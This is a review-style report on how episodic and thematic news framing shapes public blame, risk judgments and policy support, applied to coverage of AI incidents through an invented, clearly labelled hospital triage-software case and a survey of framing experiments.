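# Episodic and Thematic News Framing of AI Incidents and Public Risk Judgments

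## What episodic and thematic news frames are

Episodic and thematic frames are two ways of reporting a public issue. Journalists using an episodic frame present the issue through one event, case or person, while those using a thematic frame place events in a wider context, such as trends, statistics, causes or policy. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar drew the distinction for American television news in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), and researchers have since applied it to newspapers, headlines, charts and coverage of artificial intelligence (AI).

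When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a driverless car hits a cyclist, a reporter can cover the failure as a single event (an episodic frame) or as one of many such failures (a thematic frame). Researchers disagree about how this choice affects whom audiences blame, how risky they think AI is, and whether they want governments to regulate it.

### Framing

Entman (1993) set out to define "frame," a word scholars had long used loosely. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A writer can make a fact salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or tying it to a symbol that readers already know. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news,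 in which reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and commended American support for the other side. A story can carry a frame without including all four elements, and what the writer leaves out can matter as much as what they include.

Entman illustrates the power of framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under that programme, 22 percent chose it.

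Episodic and thematic frames are emphasis frames, which differ in the information they present as well as in wording. A story about a daughter's grief, for example, tells readers different things than a count of complaints does. Equivalency frames present the same facts in different words. *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (McLeod, Choung and colleagues, 2022) lists the choice between the two approaches among the enduring issues of framing experiments. The distinction matters for the rest of this report because when two emphasis frames produce different opinions, the different facts may explain part of the effect.

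### Episodic, thematic and mixed stories

In Iyengar's sense, an episodic report presents an issue through concrete instances, as a case study or an account of an event. A thematic report presents an issue through general outcomes and conditions. Communication scholars call both generic frames because they can apply to any subject, unlike frames that fit only one topic. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026), an article on coverage of AI and big data, classifies them this way.

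The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that advises advocates on communication. Its *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares an episodic story to a portrait taken with a telephoto lens and a thematic story to a landscape taken with a wide-angle lens. It illustrates both with newspaper stories on child obesity. The episodic one is about an eight-year-old English boy who weighed 218 pounds and whose mother the authorities investigated for possible abuse or neglect. The thematic one reports a survey of American schools, which found that 30 percent of districts had banned junk food from vending machines, up from 4 percent six years earlier.

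The obesity stories illustrate the terms but would make a poor experiment. They differ in country, facts and mood, since the boy's case is grim and the survey is good news. A reader who blames the mother after one story and credits the schools after the other could be reacting to any of these differences.

Many reports combine episodic and thematic framing. A reporter may open with one family and then turn to national figures, or end a trend piece with a single case. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) has a mixed category for such stories. The study is a content analysis, in which trained coders sorted 399 articles from five newspapers, published between 2009 and 2018, by fixed rules, and the researchers checked how well the coders agreed. Agreement across the study's categories averaged 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so Iyengar's terms,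 which he used for subjects such as poverty and crime, seem to work for describing AI coverage too. This agreement doesn't show whether the frames have the same effects when the subject is AI.

Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026), in *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text*, place thematic and episodic frames on a continuum. They showed 800 American adults the same bar charts of mass shootings in the United States, changing only the accompanying text. Some participants saw a title that counted 949 deaths since 2001. Others saw that title plus a label on the chart marking the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and the rest saw the label with a title that opened with the 19 children who died there. Participants rated the versions as increasingly episodic in that order. Even the last title called Uvalde one of many shootings, and the researchers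 note that naming a victim would have made it more episodic.

### One incident told twice

The two stories below are invented, as are the hospital, the software and the patient. Both include the same core facts: the date, the software's rating, the nurse's acceptance of it, the wait, the death and the hospital's response.

The episodic version:

> **Woman, 61, dies after AI tool misjudges chest pain**
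>
> Ellen Marsh walked into Westmere Hospital on the evening of 3 March with a tight chest and her daughter's coat round her shoulders. A triage program called Sortwell rated her case low priority, and the nurse on duty accepted the rating. Marsh waited four hours and died of a heart attack before a doctor examined her. "She kept saying she didn't want to make a fuss," her daughter said. The hospital has switched Sortwell off.

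The thematic version:

> **Hospitals rush to AI triage with no outside checks**
>
> Forty hospitals now use software to rank emergency patients, twice as many as two years ago, and no regulator tests the programs first. Doctors have reported 23 cases since last January in which the software ranked a seriously ill patient too low. At Westmere Hospital on 3 March, a program called Sortwell rated a 61-year-old woman with chest pain as low priority, and the nurse on duty accepted the rating. The woman waited four hours and died of a heart attack before a doctor examined her. The hospital has switched Sortwell off.

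Entman's four functions show how the two versions differ. In the episodic version, the problem is a death, the causes shown are a rating and a nurse, and the only remedy shown is the hospital switching off the software. In the thematic version, the problem is untested software in forty hospitals, and readers can infer a remedy although nobody in the story proposes one. The thematic version still includes the case, because both versions must contain the same core facts, so it falls slightly short of the thematic end of the continuum. A mixed version would open with Marsh and her daughter and introduce the forty hospitals halfway through.

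Marsh is the exemplar in the episodic story, meaning the person whose story a news item uses to illustrate an issue. An episodic story doesn't need an exemplar. For example, it may cover a product launch. Some coding schemes treat the personal story as a separate frame. *The Power of Framing* (2025), a study of how headlines guide online searches, uses a language model to assign each headline to a single category. Its "human interest" category covers events told from the viewpoint of those affected, while "episodic" covers specific events without much context. A classifier following those rules could well label the Marsh headline human interest, where Chuan and colleagues' coders would call it episodic. Counts of episodic coverage from different studies therefore may not measure the same thing.

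Either story could document an AI incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines the term as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The database is a public archive of such events, and its editors use a rough test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A nurse without Sortwell would probably have sent a 61-year-old with chest pain to a doctor sooner, so the Westmere death counts as an incident. If a passing doctor had noticed Marsh in time, the event would still count as a near harm, because someone outside the system prevented the harm. It usually would not count if Sortwell had caught its own error.

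The editors record claims that others have made in public without deciding whether each one is true. Listing an incident in the database does not establish who was at fault. The guide distinguishes the developer, who built or supplied the system, from the deployer, who chose or operated it, and warns that several parties may be responsible at once. At Westmere, the developer is Sortwell's maker and the deployer is the hospital, and the nurse may also be responsible.

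*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents in the archive in March 2025, with 4,743 attached reports, mostly from news and trade media. The archive would list the two Westmere stories as two reports of one incident. Each of the other 22 cases in the thematic version would need its own source and entry.

### Blame, risk and importance

Iyengar's 1989 article *How Citizens Think about National Issues* distinguishes two kinds of responsibility that are central to Iyengar's theory. Causal responsibility concerns who or what caused a problem, and treatment responsibility concerns who has the duty or the power to fix it. A reader of the Marsh story might blame the nurse for the death and still want the health ministry to test triage software. A survey that asked only "who is responsible?" would not separate these two judgments.

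A risk judgment is a person's estimate of how likely and how serious a harm is. The Marsh story vividly shows how serious the harm was but gives almost no information about how likely it is. The thematic story, with its 23 cases, seems to give a better idea of likelihood, but a reader would also need to know how many patients the software ranked and how often nurses working alone make the same mistake. Readers can't tell from either story whether Sortwell made Westmere more dangerous.

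Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of news coverage has on how important the public thinks an issue is. Researchers have studied it since the 1968 American presidential election, typically by comparing the space and prominence that news organisations give each issue with how important survey respondents consider it. If every newspaper in the country ran the Marsh story for a fortnight, people might rank AI higher among the nation's problems without thinking the software any more dangerous.

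### Tone, impact and time

A story's tone is separate from its frame, although people often take "episodic" to mean negative and "thematic" to mean balanced. An invented headline such as "Hospital's AI spots tumour that two radiologists missed" is episodic and positive, while "Complaints about AI hiring tools double in a year" is thematic and negative. Chuan and colleagues coded each article's tone separately from its frame. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), an international comparison of AI news, does not use the two frames. It instead codes stories for caution (words such as accountability, privacy and safety) and for innovation (efficiency, growth, progress), and a story can have both or neither. In practice, though, tone tends to vary with the frame. In the mass-shooting experiment, participants' mood fell by 1.77 points on a nine-point scale after the Uvalde title and by 1.28 after the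 plain thematic one, although the charts were identical.

The distinction between personal and societal impact is harder to separate from episodic and thematic framing, because Iyengar's episodic frame partly includes it. Shah, Kwak and colleagues (2004), in *The Interplay of News Frames on Cognitive Complexity*, argue that the frame combines a focus on a specific instance rather than an enduring problem with a focus on an individual rather than a society. A story can instead pair a single event with society-wide effects, as in "Fake video of finance minister sends markets tumbling" (invented), or an enduring problem with individual experiences, as in "Ten years of automated benefit checks, told by five families" (also invented). In Chuan and colleagues' sample, the coders marked 244 articles as episodic and 101 as personal, so most of the episodic articles cannot have been personal.

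Shah and colleagues showed that an experimenter can vary the social level by itself. They played radio reports about urban growth to 379 people in and around Madison, Wisconsin. Some heard residents describe the effects on their families, some heard only about effects on the community, and some heard both. Each report described either gains or losses, which made six versions with the same underlying facts. Listeners gave the most detailed accounts of the issue after hearing about gains to the community, a result that depends on the combination of the two elements. The Westmere pair doesn't separate its elements in this way. Marsh's story combines one event with one person, so if its readers assign blame differently, the pair cannot show whether the event or the person made the difference.

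AI coverage adds a distinction between present harm and future catastrophe, and either subject can be framed episodically or thematically. The headline "Physicist tells senators AI could end human life" (invented) is episodic because it reports a single speech, even though the speech is about a future catastrophe. The Westmere story is thematic, but it covers present harm to misjudged patients, one of whom has already died.

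In real headlines, too, a story's frame doesn't depend on whether it is about the present or the future. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, call the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident "eventy" and list stories that don't meet it. One is "China develops AI 'prosecutor' to press charges 'with 97% accuracy'", which is episodic because it reports a single development, but was excluded because the harm had not happened yet. Another, "AI and deepfakes present new risks for internet relationships", is about something already under way, but it is thematic and fails the definition because it gives no specific example. The database has a separate category, the AI issue, for alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

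In Chuan and colleagues' sample of newspaper articles, those mainly about the threat from AI tended to use both the thematic and the societal frame. Comparing published episodic and thematic AI stories therefore also means comparing subjects, and an apparent effect of the frame may instead come from the fear of runaway machines.

Iyengar argues that stories about single cases shift public blame towards individuals and away from institutions and governments. Others argue that a single case builds demand for action because it stirs stronger feelings. A third view is that the amount of coverage affects the public more than the frame does.

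## The view that single-case stories turn blame towards individuals

Television news showed viewers one mugging, one hijacking or one family without money for food at a time. Iyengar thought this taught them to blame the people on the screen for problems that governments could do something about. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) extended the argument to elections, claiming that viewers hold politicians less accountable when they lose sight of the link between a national problem and what politicians did about it.

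### How the argument runs

The turn towards blaming individuals starts in the newsroom, where events are easier than trends to film and to tell in two minutes. Newspapers have more room, but they seem to favour events too. Pew Research Center (1998) found that only 12 percent of newspaper stories mainly explained how something worked or set it in a trend or its history. Policy stories made up 8 percent of front-page pieces.

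Stories about single events feature particular people. *Prime Suspects*, a study of local television news in Los Angeles, describes the regular cast of a crime report as the victim or the victim's family, the suspect, a bystander and the police. The suspect matters most because the suspect's actions drive the story, yet viewers typically learn nothing about the suspect beyond race or gender. A viewer who wonders why a robbery happened therefore has little to point to except the suspect. Iyengar (1987), in *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, reported that people spontaneously come up with causes even for complicated national issues.

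When a story leads people to blame an individual for a problem, they look for a remedy in dealing with that person rather than in policy. If they blame a robbery on the robber, for example, the remedy is to catch the robber. The FrameWorks Institute distinguishes fixing the person who has a problem from fixing the conditions that led to it. It says an episodic story treats its audience as consumers who need better information, while a thematic story treats them as citizens who might want better policies. Iyengar provided a theoretical basis for this view in *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, proposing that people's opinion on an issue depends mainly on whom they hold responsible for it. On this account, someone who thinks poor people cause their own poverty has little reason to want the government to spend more on it.

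In the 1987 article, viewers' explanations of national problems in turn affected how well they thought the president was doing. When poverty rises, people who attribute it to the poor judge the president more favorably than others do.

On this view, audiences can end up with a poor idea of why robberies happen even if every report of a robbery is accurate and unslanted. Viewers don't have to be unusually careless or prejudiced either.

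### The television experiments

Iyengar tested the middle of this chain, from story to blame. According to anonymous study notes on the 1987 article (2008), participants watched seven news stories, one of which Iyengar had manipulated, and then answered open-ended questions. The six ordinary stories make it hard to guess the study's purpose, and the open-ended questions let people name their own causes instead of choosing from a list.

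For the 1989 study, Iyengar recruited participants in Suffolk County, New York, who filled in questionnaires before and after watching videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism. The 1991 book added a content analysis and a correlational analysis to the experiments. It also covered unemployment and the Iran-Contra affair (the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran). Iran-Contra is an odd case for the theory because the individuals in that story were government officials, so blaming them was much the same as blaming the government.

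Accounts of the work agree best on poverty. When a story presented poverty as a general condition, viewers tended to blame causes such as failed government programmes or the state of the economy. When it presented particular poor people, viewers were more likely to blame the poor. According to the study notes, answers also depended to some extent on the race of the person in the story, so the choice of person in an episodic report can itself affect viewers' judgments. In 1996, Iyengar wrote that episodic coverage leads viewers to attribute both poverty and terrorism to private actors.

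According to the summary of the 1987 article, television frames "significantly" influenced explanations. But Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, write that the results of the experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment were in the direction Iyengar predicted but were not statistically significant. These descriptions are hard to reconcile unless the effect was strong in some comparisons and weak in others. Shah and colleagues also thought the findings were inconsistent, and suspected this was because Iyengar had conflated single events with single people.

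The evidence looks thinnest for unemployment. One version of that story covered high unemployment in general, and another focused on an unemployed person. Viewers of the personal version gave President Reagan more support, and student study notes say this was because they saw joblessness as an individual's problem. Those notes are weak evidence, though, and Springer and Harwood count unemployment among the issues on which Iyengar's results fell short. There is also reason to expect a weak effect, since almost everyone has heard that jobs disappear in a recession and can think of that explanation even when a story shows only one jobless person.

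The same notes suggest that framing has the most effect on the least informed people. If that is right, it should strongly affect how people judge AI incidents, since few have a settled view of why, for example, a hospital's triage software goes wrong.

### Does blame carry the effect?

Iyengar argued that a story changes whom people blame, and that blame then changes what they want done. Evidence for each step alone does not show that stories change policy opinions through blame. Springer and Harwood set out to test whether they do.

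They randomly assigned 197 students, aged 18 to 27, at a large university in the American southwest to read one of four articles. Three argued for abolishing Social Security, the American state pension. The thematic article relied on statistics, with a chart. The two episodic articles each told the story of a retired man who wanted the programme abolished, with his photograph. One man was a 73-year-old chief executive with a business degree who was retiring by choice. The other was 65, had finished his education at high school, and had to retire because his memory was failing. A control group read about personality genes in bees.

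Afterwards the students rated their support for Social Security and how much responsibility older adults and the government each have for paying for retirement. The last two ratings measure what Iyengar calls treatment responsibility. The averages below are on scales from 1 to 5.

| Article | Support for Social Security | Responsibility of older adults | Responsibility of government |
|---|---|---|---|
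| Chief executive | 3.58 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| Man with failing memory | 3.48 | 3.87 | 3.43 |
| Statistics | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Bees (control) | 3.74 | 3.96 | 3.39 |

Both personal stories left students less supportive of Social Security than the statistics did. The gap was roughly 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for the story about the chief executive and 0.6 for the one about the other man, which is fairly large for one short article.

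The evidence that blame was the mechanism was weaker. For the story about the chief executive, about 24 percent of the effect passed through the belief that older people should pay for their own retirement, and about 19 percent through the belief that the government has less of a duty to help. For the story about the man with the failing memory, neither path was significant, although the story lowered support for Social Security slightly more. The story with the larger effect therefore worked without any detectable shift in blame. Springer and Harwood conclude that Iyengar's emphasis on blame "is not entirely warranted". They suspect that the chief executive suited the message better, because a man losing his memory is himself an example of why people need a state pension. But they offered this explanation after the fact, and their check on the two characters failed because students found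 both men equally typical of older people.

Students who had read nothing about pensions already gave older adults a good deal of responsibility (3.96). The chief executive's story raised that by 0.16, which was not significant, while the statistics lowered it by 0.34, which was marginally significant. The difference between the two may come more from background information turning blame away from individuals than from single cases turning it towards them. Americans may start out fairly individualist about pensions, and an episodic story may not change that.

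Two features of the experiment limit how well it applies to news of AI failures. The retired men argued for a policy, which the subject of an incident report usually doesn't do. The link between blame and opinion is also a correlation, as Springer and Harwood acknowledge, so students who already disliked Social Security may have decided afterwards that people ought to save.

In Hart (2011), participants read either an episodic or a thematic account of how climate change affects polar bears. Those who read the thematic version supported climate policies more. The two groups did not differ in their willingness to change their own behaviour, although the episodic version might have been expected to increase it if it had led readers to see the problem as a matter for individuals.

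Readers don't blame a polar bear for melting ice, so if the single case in Hart's study weakened support for policy, it probably did so for some reason other than blame. Perhaps one bear just seems like a small problem. Many people harmed by AI systems are also blameless, and Hart's result suggests that a story about one of them could still reduce support for policy without making anyone blame the victim.

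### Three versions of one crash

The closest thing to an AI incident in this literature is a road crash. In a crash, a machine injures someone, a person was supposed to be in control of it, and both were part of a system that somebody designed.

*Editorial Patterns in Bicyclist and Pedestrian Crash Reporting* (Ralph, Iacobucci and colleagues, 2019) analyses 200 American local newspaper and television reports from February and March 2018, half about pedestrians and half about cyclists. Only 6 percent were mainly thematic, and 16 percent had any thematic element, most often a count of crashes in the area. Seven percent mentioned the design of the road. None quoted a planner, traffic engineer or similar expert, and nearly all the information came from the police. In one report, a police chief said two recent deaths were unrelated, and in another, a police spokesperson denied any connection between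 five crashes in a single month.

About half the headlines also took the form "a pedestrian was hit", with no mention of who or what did the hitting, and 27 percent of the articles never mentioned a driver. The sample is small and covers one winter. The coders agreed well on most items but poorly on a few, including whether an article implied that the victim could have avoided the crash. Without accusing reporters of malice, Ralph and colleagues point to young staff on short deadlines who work from police reports, and to police officers who avoid implicating a driver unless there is a charge.

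In a later experiment, reported in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*, Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three reports of the same invented crash, in which a driver kills a 46-year-old man crossing North Main Street on a Saturday evening. In all three, the police are investigating, and the driver was sober and stayed at the scene. *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions*, a handout on the research, reprints the reports.

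| | Pedestrian-focused | Driver-focused | Thematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Pedestrian struck and killed | Driver hits, kills pedestrian | As driver-focused, adding that pedestrian deaths are rising across the city |
| Word for the event | Accident | Crash | Crash |
| Detail about the man | Wore dark clothing | None | Was crossing between a bus stop and a pharmacy |
| Background | None | None | Eighth pedestrian death this year, up 20%; three deaths on this stretch; fast traffic and few streetlights |
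| Readers in favour of changes to the road | 85.3% | 85.2% | 93.4% |

The pedestrian-focused and driver-focused versions are both episodic, so Iyengar would have predicted that switching between them would move blame from one individual to another without changing readers' views of the street. Moving from the first to the second cut the blame readers put on the victim by 30 percent and raised the blame they put on the driver, while support for road changes stayed at about 85 percent.

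The thematic version did change readers' view of the street. Gizmodo, which reported the percentages, notes that these readers were much more likely to blame "other" factors, a category the researchers left vague. Hannigan (2021), in a Rutgers University summary of the experiment, describes a shift in blame from the pedestrian to features of the roadway, which seems a fair reading because the story had just mentioned speed and poor lighting. Readers of the thematic version were also more likely to favour lower speed limits and a redesigned street.

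The gap in support for road changes is about eight points. In one sense that is modest, because a large majority wanted changes even after reading an ordinary single-case report. If a strong version of Iyengar's argument were right, we would expect more resistance. But the share who did not support changes fell from about 15 percent to under 7, which could matter in a town where the council is split.

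### Was it the frame or the facts?

The thematic readers also knew more, having learnt that traffic on this stretch of Main Street is fast, that the road is badly lit and that three pedestrians have died there. People who learn this are likely to favour slower traffic and better lighting, which could explain the whole eight points without any theory of frames.

This is a serious objection, and research on persuasion supports it. Coppock (2016) combined 20 experiments and found that people shift their political views slightly towards the information they receive, whatever their background or prior opinion. In most cases the change lasted at least ten days. A rise of a few points after a paragraph of facts fits that pattern. It also fits badly with Iyengar's own definition of framing, because a new paragraph with a death toll is hardly one of the "subtle alterations in the statement or presentation"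 of a problem that Druckman (2001) quotes from the 1991 book.

A controlled comparison partly answers this objection. Springer and Harwood gave all three of their pension articles the same background information, the same number of arguments and similar language, and the personal stories still lowered support for Social Security more than the statistics did. Information alone can't explain that difference. But a pensioner who argues against pensions is himself a kind of evidence, because a student might reasonably think that if even he doesn't want the money, the programme matters less than everyone says. So the frames were not perfectly matched, and it is hard to see how they could be.

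A better reply is that in news, the context *is* the thematic frame. A reporter can't place a crash in a trend without reporting the trend, and no editor chooses between two stories with exactly the same facts. A study of how a change in coverage would affect public opinion should therefore test the frame and the added facts together, as Goddard and colleagues did. Springer and Harwood concede that holding the content constant makes a result cleaner but less like real news.

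This reply narrows the claim, however, to saying that readers who learn about causes in the system blame the system more. That is true and useful but less surprising than a claim about presentation. The reply also makes the direction of the effect depend on the facts. Suppose the thematic story had reported that pedestrian deaths were down 20 percent and that Main Street was slow and well lit. If the effect comes from the information, support for road changes should fall. If it comes partly from the frame, readers should still see crashes as the city's responsibility. Goddard and colleagues did not include such a version, and it would be the most informative one to add.

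### What the view predicts for the Westmere stories

The view predicts that readers of the episodic Westmere story will mostly blame the nurse, Sortwell or Ellen Marsh herself. Marsh may get more blame than she deserves. Her daughter's remark that she "didn't want to make a fuss" is like the dark clothing in the crash report, since it hints that Marsh might have lived if she had spoken up. The view also predicts that readers will be fairly content with the hospital's remedy of switching Sortwell off, because the case then looks closed.

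Readers of the thematic story should blame the hospitals that rushed to buy the software and the authorities that let them, and more of them than readers of Marsh's story should want the government to test such programs. The crash experiment suggests a gap of perhaps several points, with many readers of Marsh's story wanting tests too. It is a loose guide at best, because roads have long been a public responsibility and people may not yet think of triage software that way. Other researchers have found that some personal stories increase blame of the government, which would reverse the prediction.

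Sortwell is hard to fit into this view because Iyengar sorted blame between private individuals and society or government, and a computer program belongs to neither group. A reader might treat it like a careless nurse, one bad actor whom the hospital has now removed. Or the reader might treat it as a faulty product and ask who allowed it onto the ward, which leads back to the government even from a single case. Hannigan raises a similar problem, objecting to the phrase "a car hit a person" because it gives agency to an object, but allowing that self-driving cars will change this. Phrasing that gives agency to Sortwell is also accurate, and the crash experiment can't show where readers place blame when there is no driver to name.

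The objection about facts also applies to the Westmere pair. Only the thematic version mentions that no regulator tests the programs, so its readers might call for tests simply because they have just learned that there are none. An easy way to check would be to add that sentence to Marsh's story and change nothing else.

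## The view that single-case stories build support for government action

Many journalists and politicians expect a story about one person to put more pressure on a government than a statistic would. Ronald Reagan complained when television networks interviewed "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job, assuming that viewers would blame the president more for one jobless man than for an unemployment figure. Iyengar's experiments suggested the opposite, but several later studies support Reagan's assumption.

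### One person against the numbers

*Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) reviews the research behind this view. Part of that research is known as exemplification theory, which holds that exemplars, the individual people or cases in a story, influence an audience more than base rates, the overall figures for how common something is. The usual explanation is that exemplars stir feelings in a way that figures don't. In experiments, a single exemplar can outweigh a base rate that contradicts it, even when the researchers tell participants that the exemplar is atypical. Exemplars quoted directly have more influence than those the reporter paraphrases.

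Related research compares identified victims with statistical ones. In one experiment, some participants read that Jill has a rare and untreatable neurological disorder, while others read that dozens of women have it. People generally favour more aid for someone like Jill than for the larger group.

These experiments control the differences between stories better than Iyengar's did. He used real television reports, so the episodic and thematic versions differed in language, pictures and often in who appeared on screen. The versions of the invented story about Jill differed only in a few words. But participants mostly judged how much help a victim should get, without being told that the government would provide it. A reader could therefore pity Jill and give her money without having an opinion on health policy.

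For pity to lead to support for government action, readers also have to see the person as representative of many others, remember the story and perhaps repeat it, and conclude that someone in power should act.

### Blaming the government

In *Political news with a personal touch*, Boukes and colleagues (2015) showed some participants a television news item with a human interest frame, which uses ordinary people as exemplars of a political issue. These viewers held the government more responsible for the problem, which made them less willing to let it cut spending on the issue. Iyengar also found that stories affect opinion by changing whom viewers blame, but in his work episodic stories led viewers to hold the government less responsible. Boukes and colleagues conclude that their results fit exemplification theory and contradict the findings on episodic framing.

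The story affected opinion indirectly, by changing viewers' beliefs about responsibility. Such an effect can be real even when the overall change in opinion is small, because the same story may also put some viewers off in other ways.

A smaller experiment, *Who is responsible?*, also found a shift towards blaming society, and suggests that the shift depends on the viewer. Eighty people watched news stories, some with emotional case studies, and a week later explained the causes of social problems in their own words. After the personal stories, people who scored high on empathy shifted further towards blaming society than people who scored low. Eighty is a small sample for comparing types of people, but the week's delay makes the result more interesting than one from a questionnaire given straight after the broadcast.

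In *Catch me if you can*, Geise and Maubach (2024) gave 143 students at a German university an article on animal welfare, placed among news items on other subjects. The text allowed for blaming either individuals or the government, and only the photograph differed between versions. The episodic version showed people doing something to support animal welfare, and the thematic version showed farm animals where they live. An eye tracker recorded how long each student looked at each part of the page.

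Students looked at the episodic photograph for about 6.4 seconds and at the thematic one for 3.4. Those who saw the episodic version agreed more strongly that politicians care too little about protecting animals, and that "each and every one of us" does too. They also gave more support to stricter rules (d = 0.39). The differences in agreement and support were each about half a point on a five-point scale.

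Blame for individuals and blame for politicians therefore rose together, whereas Iyengar would have expected one to replace the other. The wording may explain this, because "each and every one of us" does not really refer to an individual in Iyengar's sense. A student can easily think that the public and politicians both neglect animals. The text was identical across versions, so the objection raised by the crash experiment, that thematic readers simply know more facts, is weaker here. But each version had only one photograph, and two photographs can differ in many ways besides their frame.

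### Bills with a victim's story attached

American lawmakers often name a bill after the victim of the event that prompted it, as with Megan's Law, which required public registers of sex offenders. *Driving Public Support* (Socia, 2022) cites research showing that more than half of the federal laws named after victims first failed without a name and passed only after their sponsors refiled them with one. This suggests that naming a bill helps it pass, but the figure leaves out named bills that never passed, and sponsors may have changed more than the title.

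Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues (2026) tested the practice in *The power of victim narrative*, which reports three experiments with a total of 671 participants. The table shows the two experiments in which some participants read a bill alone and others read it with a victim's name and story. The figures come from Petrova (2026), *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*.

| Participants | Bill | Approval without the story | Approval with the story |
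|---|---|---|---|
| 112 university students | Restricts solitary confinement in juvenile detention | About 75% | 100% |
| 194 adults online | Requires drug and alcohol monitors for people on parole | About 60% | Nearly 80% |

The story in the solitary confinement experiment was about Rosemary, a teenager with a history of depression who died by suicide after six weeks alone in a cell. It persuaded everyone who read it to support the bill, but emotion does not explain all of the difference between them and the students who saw only the legal text. Several students in the second group disliked solitary confinement and voted against the bill because they thought it promoted the practice, a mistake that none of the story's readers made.

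In the parole experiment, the story was about a teenager killed by an intoxicated driver. Readers felt more sympathy, which statistically accounted for the extra votes. Reed and colleagues had also suspected that the story would make people see parolees as less than fully human, but it didn't.

The remaining experiment, with 365 undergraduates, separated the effect of the name from that of the story. The story raised approval, but the name alone made no significant difference. The story again increased sympathy, but this time sympathy did not explain the votes. The two experiments used such similar materials that their results on this point should match, so it is unclear how far sympathy drives the effect.

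The comparison group in these experiments read only the bill, with no thematic information such as figures on how many teenagers harm themselves in solitary confinement. The experiments therefore show that a story works better than no story, but not that it works better than a thematic account. The bills were also already fairly popular.

Socia's experiment comes closer to the comparison we want. A thousand American adults read about a proposed law with harsh new penalties for using a phone while driving. Some read that the legislator was responding to recent high-profile accidents, and the rest read that the legislator was responding to the death of one named pedestrian. Socia estimated that readers of the single case were 1.61 times as likely to support the law strongly. Each named version also included a short account of the death, so the story may again have mattered more than the name.

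Legal commentators dislike these laws for the same reason that they win support. *Why laws named after tragedies win public support*, a release from Reed's university, UTEP, describes the worry about "lawmaking by anecdote", in which one emotional case leads to a quick fix that doesn't address the wider problem. A story can build support for government action, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it helps people tell a good bill from a bad one.

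### Strong feelings, modest persuasion

Episodic stories that stir more feeling than thematic ones often don't persuade more people, so sympathy can't be the whole explanation. Gross (2008), in *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, ran two experiments with a newspaper column against mandatory minimum sentencing, which requires judges to impose at least a set prison term. Some participants read a thematic version of the column, and others read one of two episodic versions about a woman who had received a harsh sentence.

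The episodic versions were more emotionally engaging, and readers who felt sympathy and pity for the woman opposed the policy more. Yet the thematic column was more persuasive once Gross accounted for the effect of emotion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman's story raises opposition by five points through pity alone, while the thematic column raises it by five points through its argument. The two columns have the same total effect, but after subtracting the part due to pity, the thematic column's effect is five points larger.

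In *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks*, Aarøe and Petersen (2020) examine how news stories travel from person to person, and their appendix reviews the earlier experiments. They interpret both Gross's study and Aarøe's 2011 study as showing no difference in policy support between readers of episodic stories and readers of thematic ones. According to Geise and Maubach, Aarøe's episodic stories stirred stronger emotions. Aarøe suggested that such stories are better at turning a reader's feelings into support for the position the story argues. If so, episodic stories would have no particular advantage with readers who feel little.

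Emotion was a poor predictor of policy support in the animal welfare experiment too. The students who saw the thematic photograph reported more anger, and also more joy, affection, pleasure and satisfaction, than those who saw the episodic one, but the episodic photograph raised support for stricter rules. Geise and Maubach could trace part of this effect from looking longer, to blaming politicians, to wanting stricter laws, but emotion did not mediate it. Perhaps the thematic photograph moved people more because it showed the animals themselves. If so, experimenters cannot assume that an episodic story will be the more emotional one.

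### Remembering and retelling

The case for this view looks better when opinion is measured a day or two after reading. Most framing experiments measure it immediately, when a statistic is still fresh. Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022), in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, measured beliefs twice, a day apart. Participants guessed whether a randomly chosen review of a product was positive, and better guesses raised their chance of winning $30. Beforehand, they received a statistic (such as that 4 of 13 sampled reviews were positive), a story about one review, or nothing. In one story, a diner gets stale fish and a rude waiter and vows never to return.

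The effect of the stories on people's guesses faded by 33 percent in a day, while the effect of the statistics faded by 73 percent. If a story and a statistic each moved someone's estimate by ten points on Monday, the story's effect would still be nearly seven points on Tuesday, and the statistic's would be less than three.

The main reason was forgetting. Participants failed to recall the information in 73 percent of cases when it was a statistic and in 39 percent when it was a story. Among those who recalled it correctly, the effects of statistics and stories lasted almost equally well. Graeber and colleagues think statistics fade because they resemble one another, so people mix up one product's numbers with another's. When they asked participants to imagine a typical review to go with a statistic, the statistic had more effect the next day. The effect of stories also faded more when the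 stories shared details with each other.

That last finding may matter for AI, since a patient's death caused by triage software could be memorable as the first such case and much less so as the tenth. But people have no political stake in restaurant reviews, and they might remember a statistic better if it were about an issue they care about.

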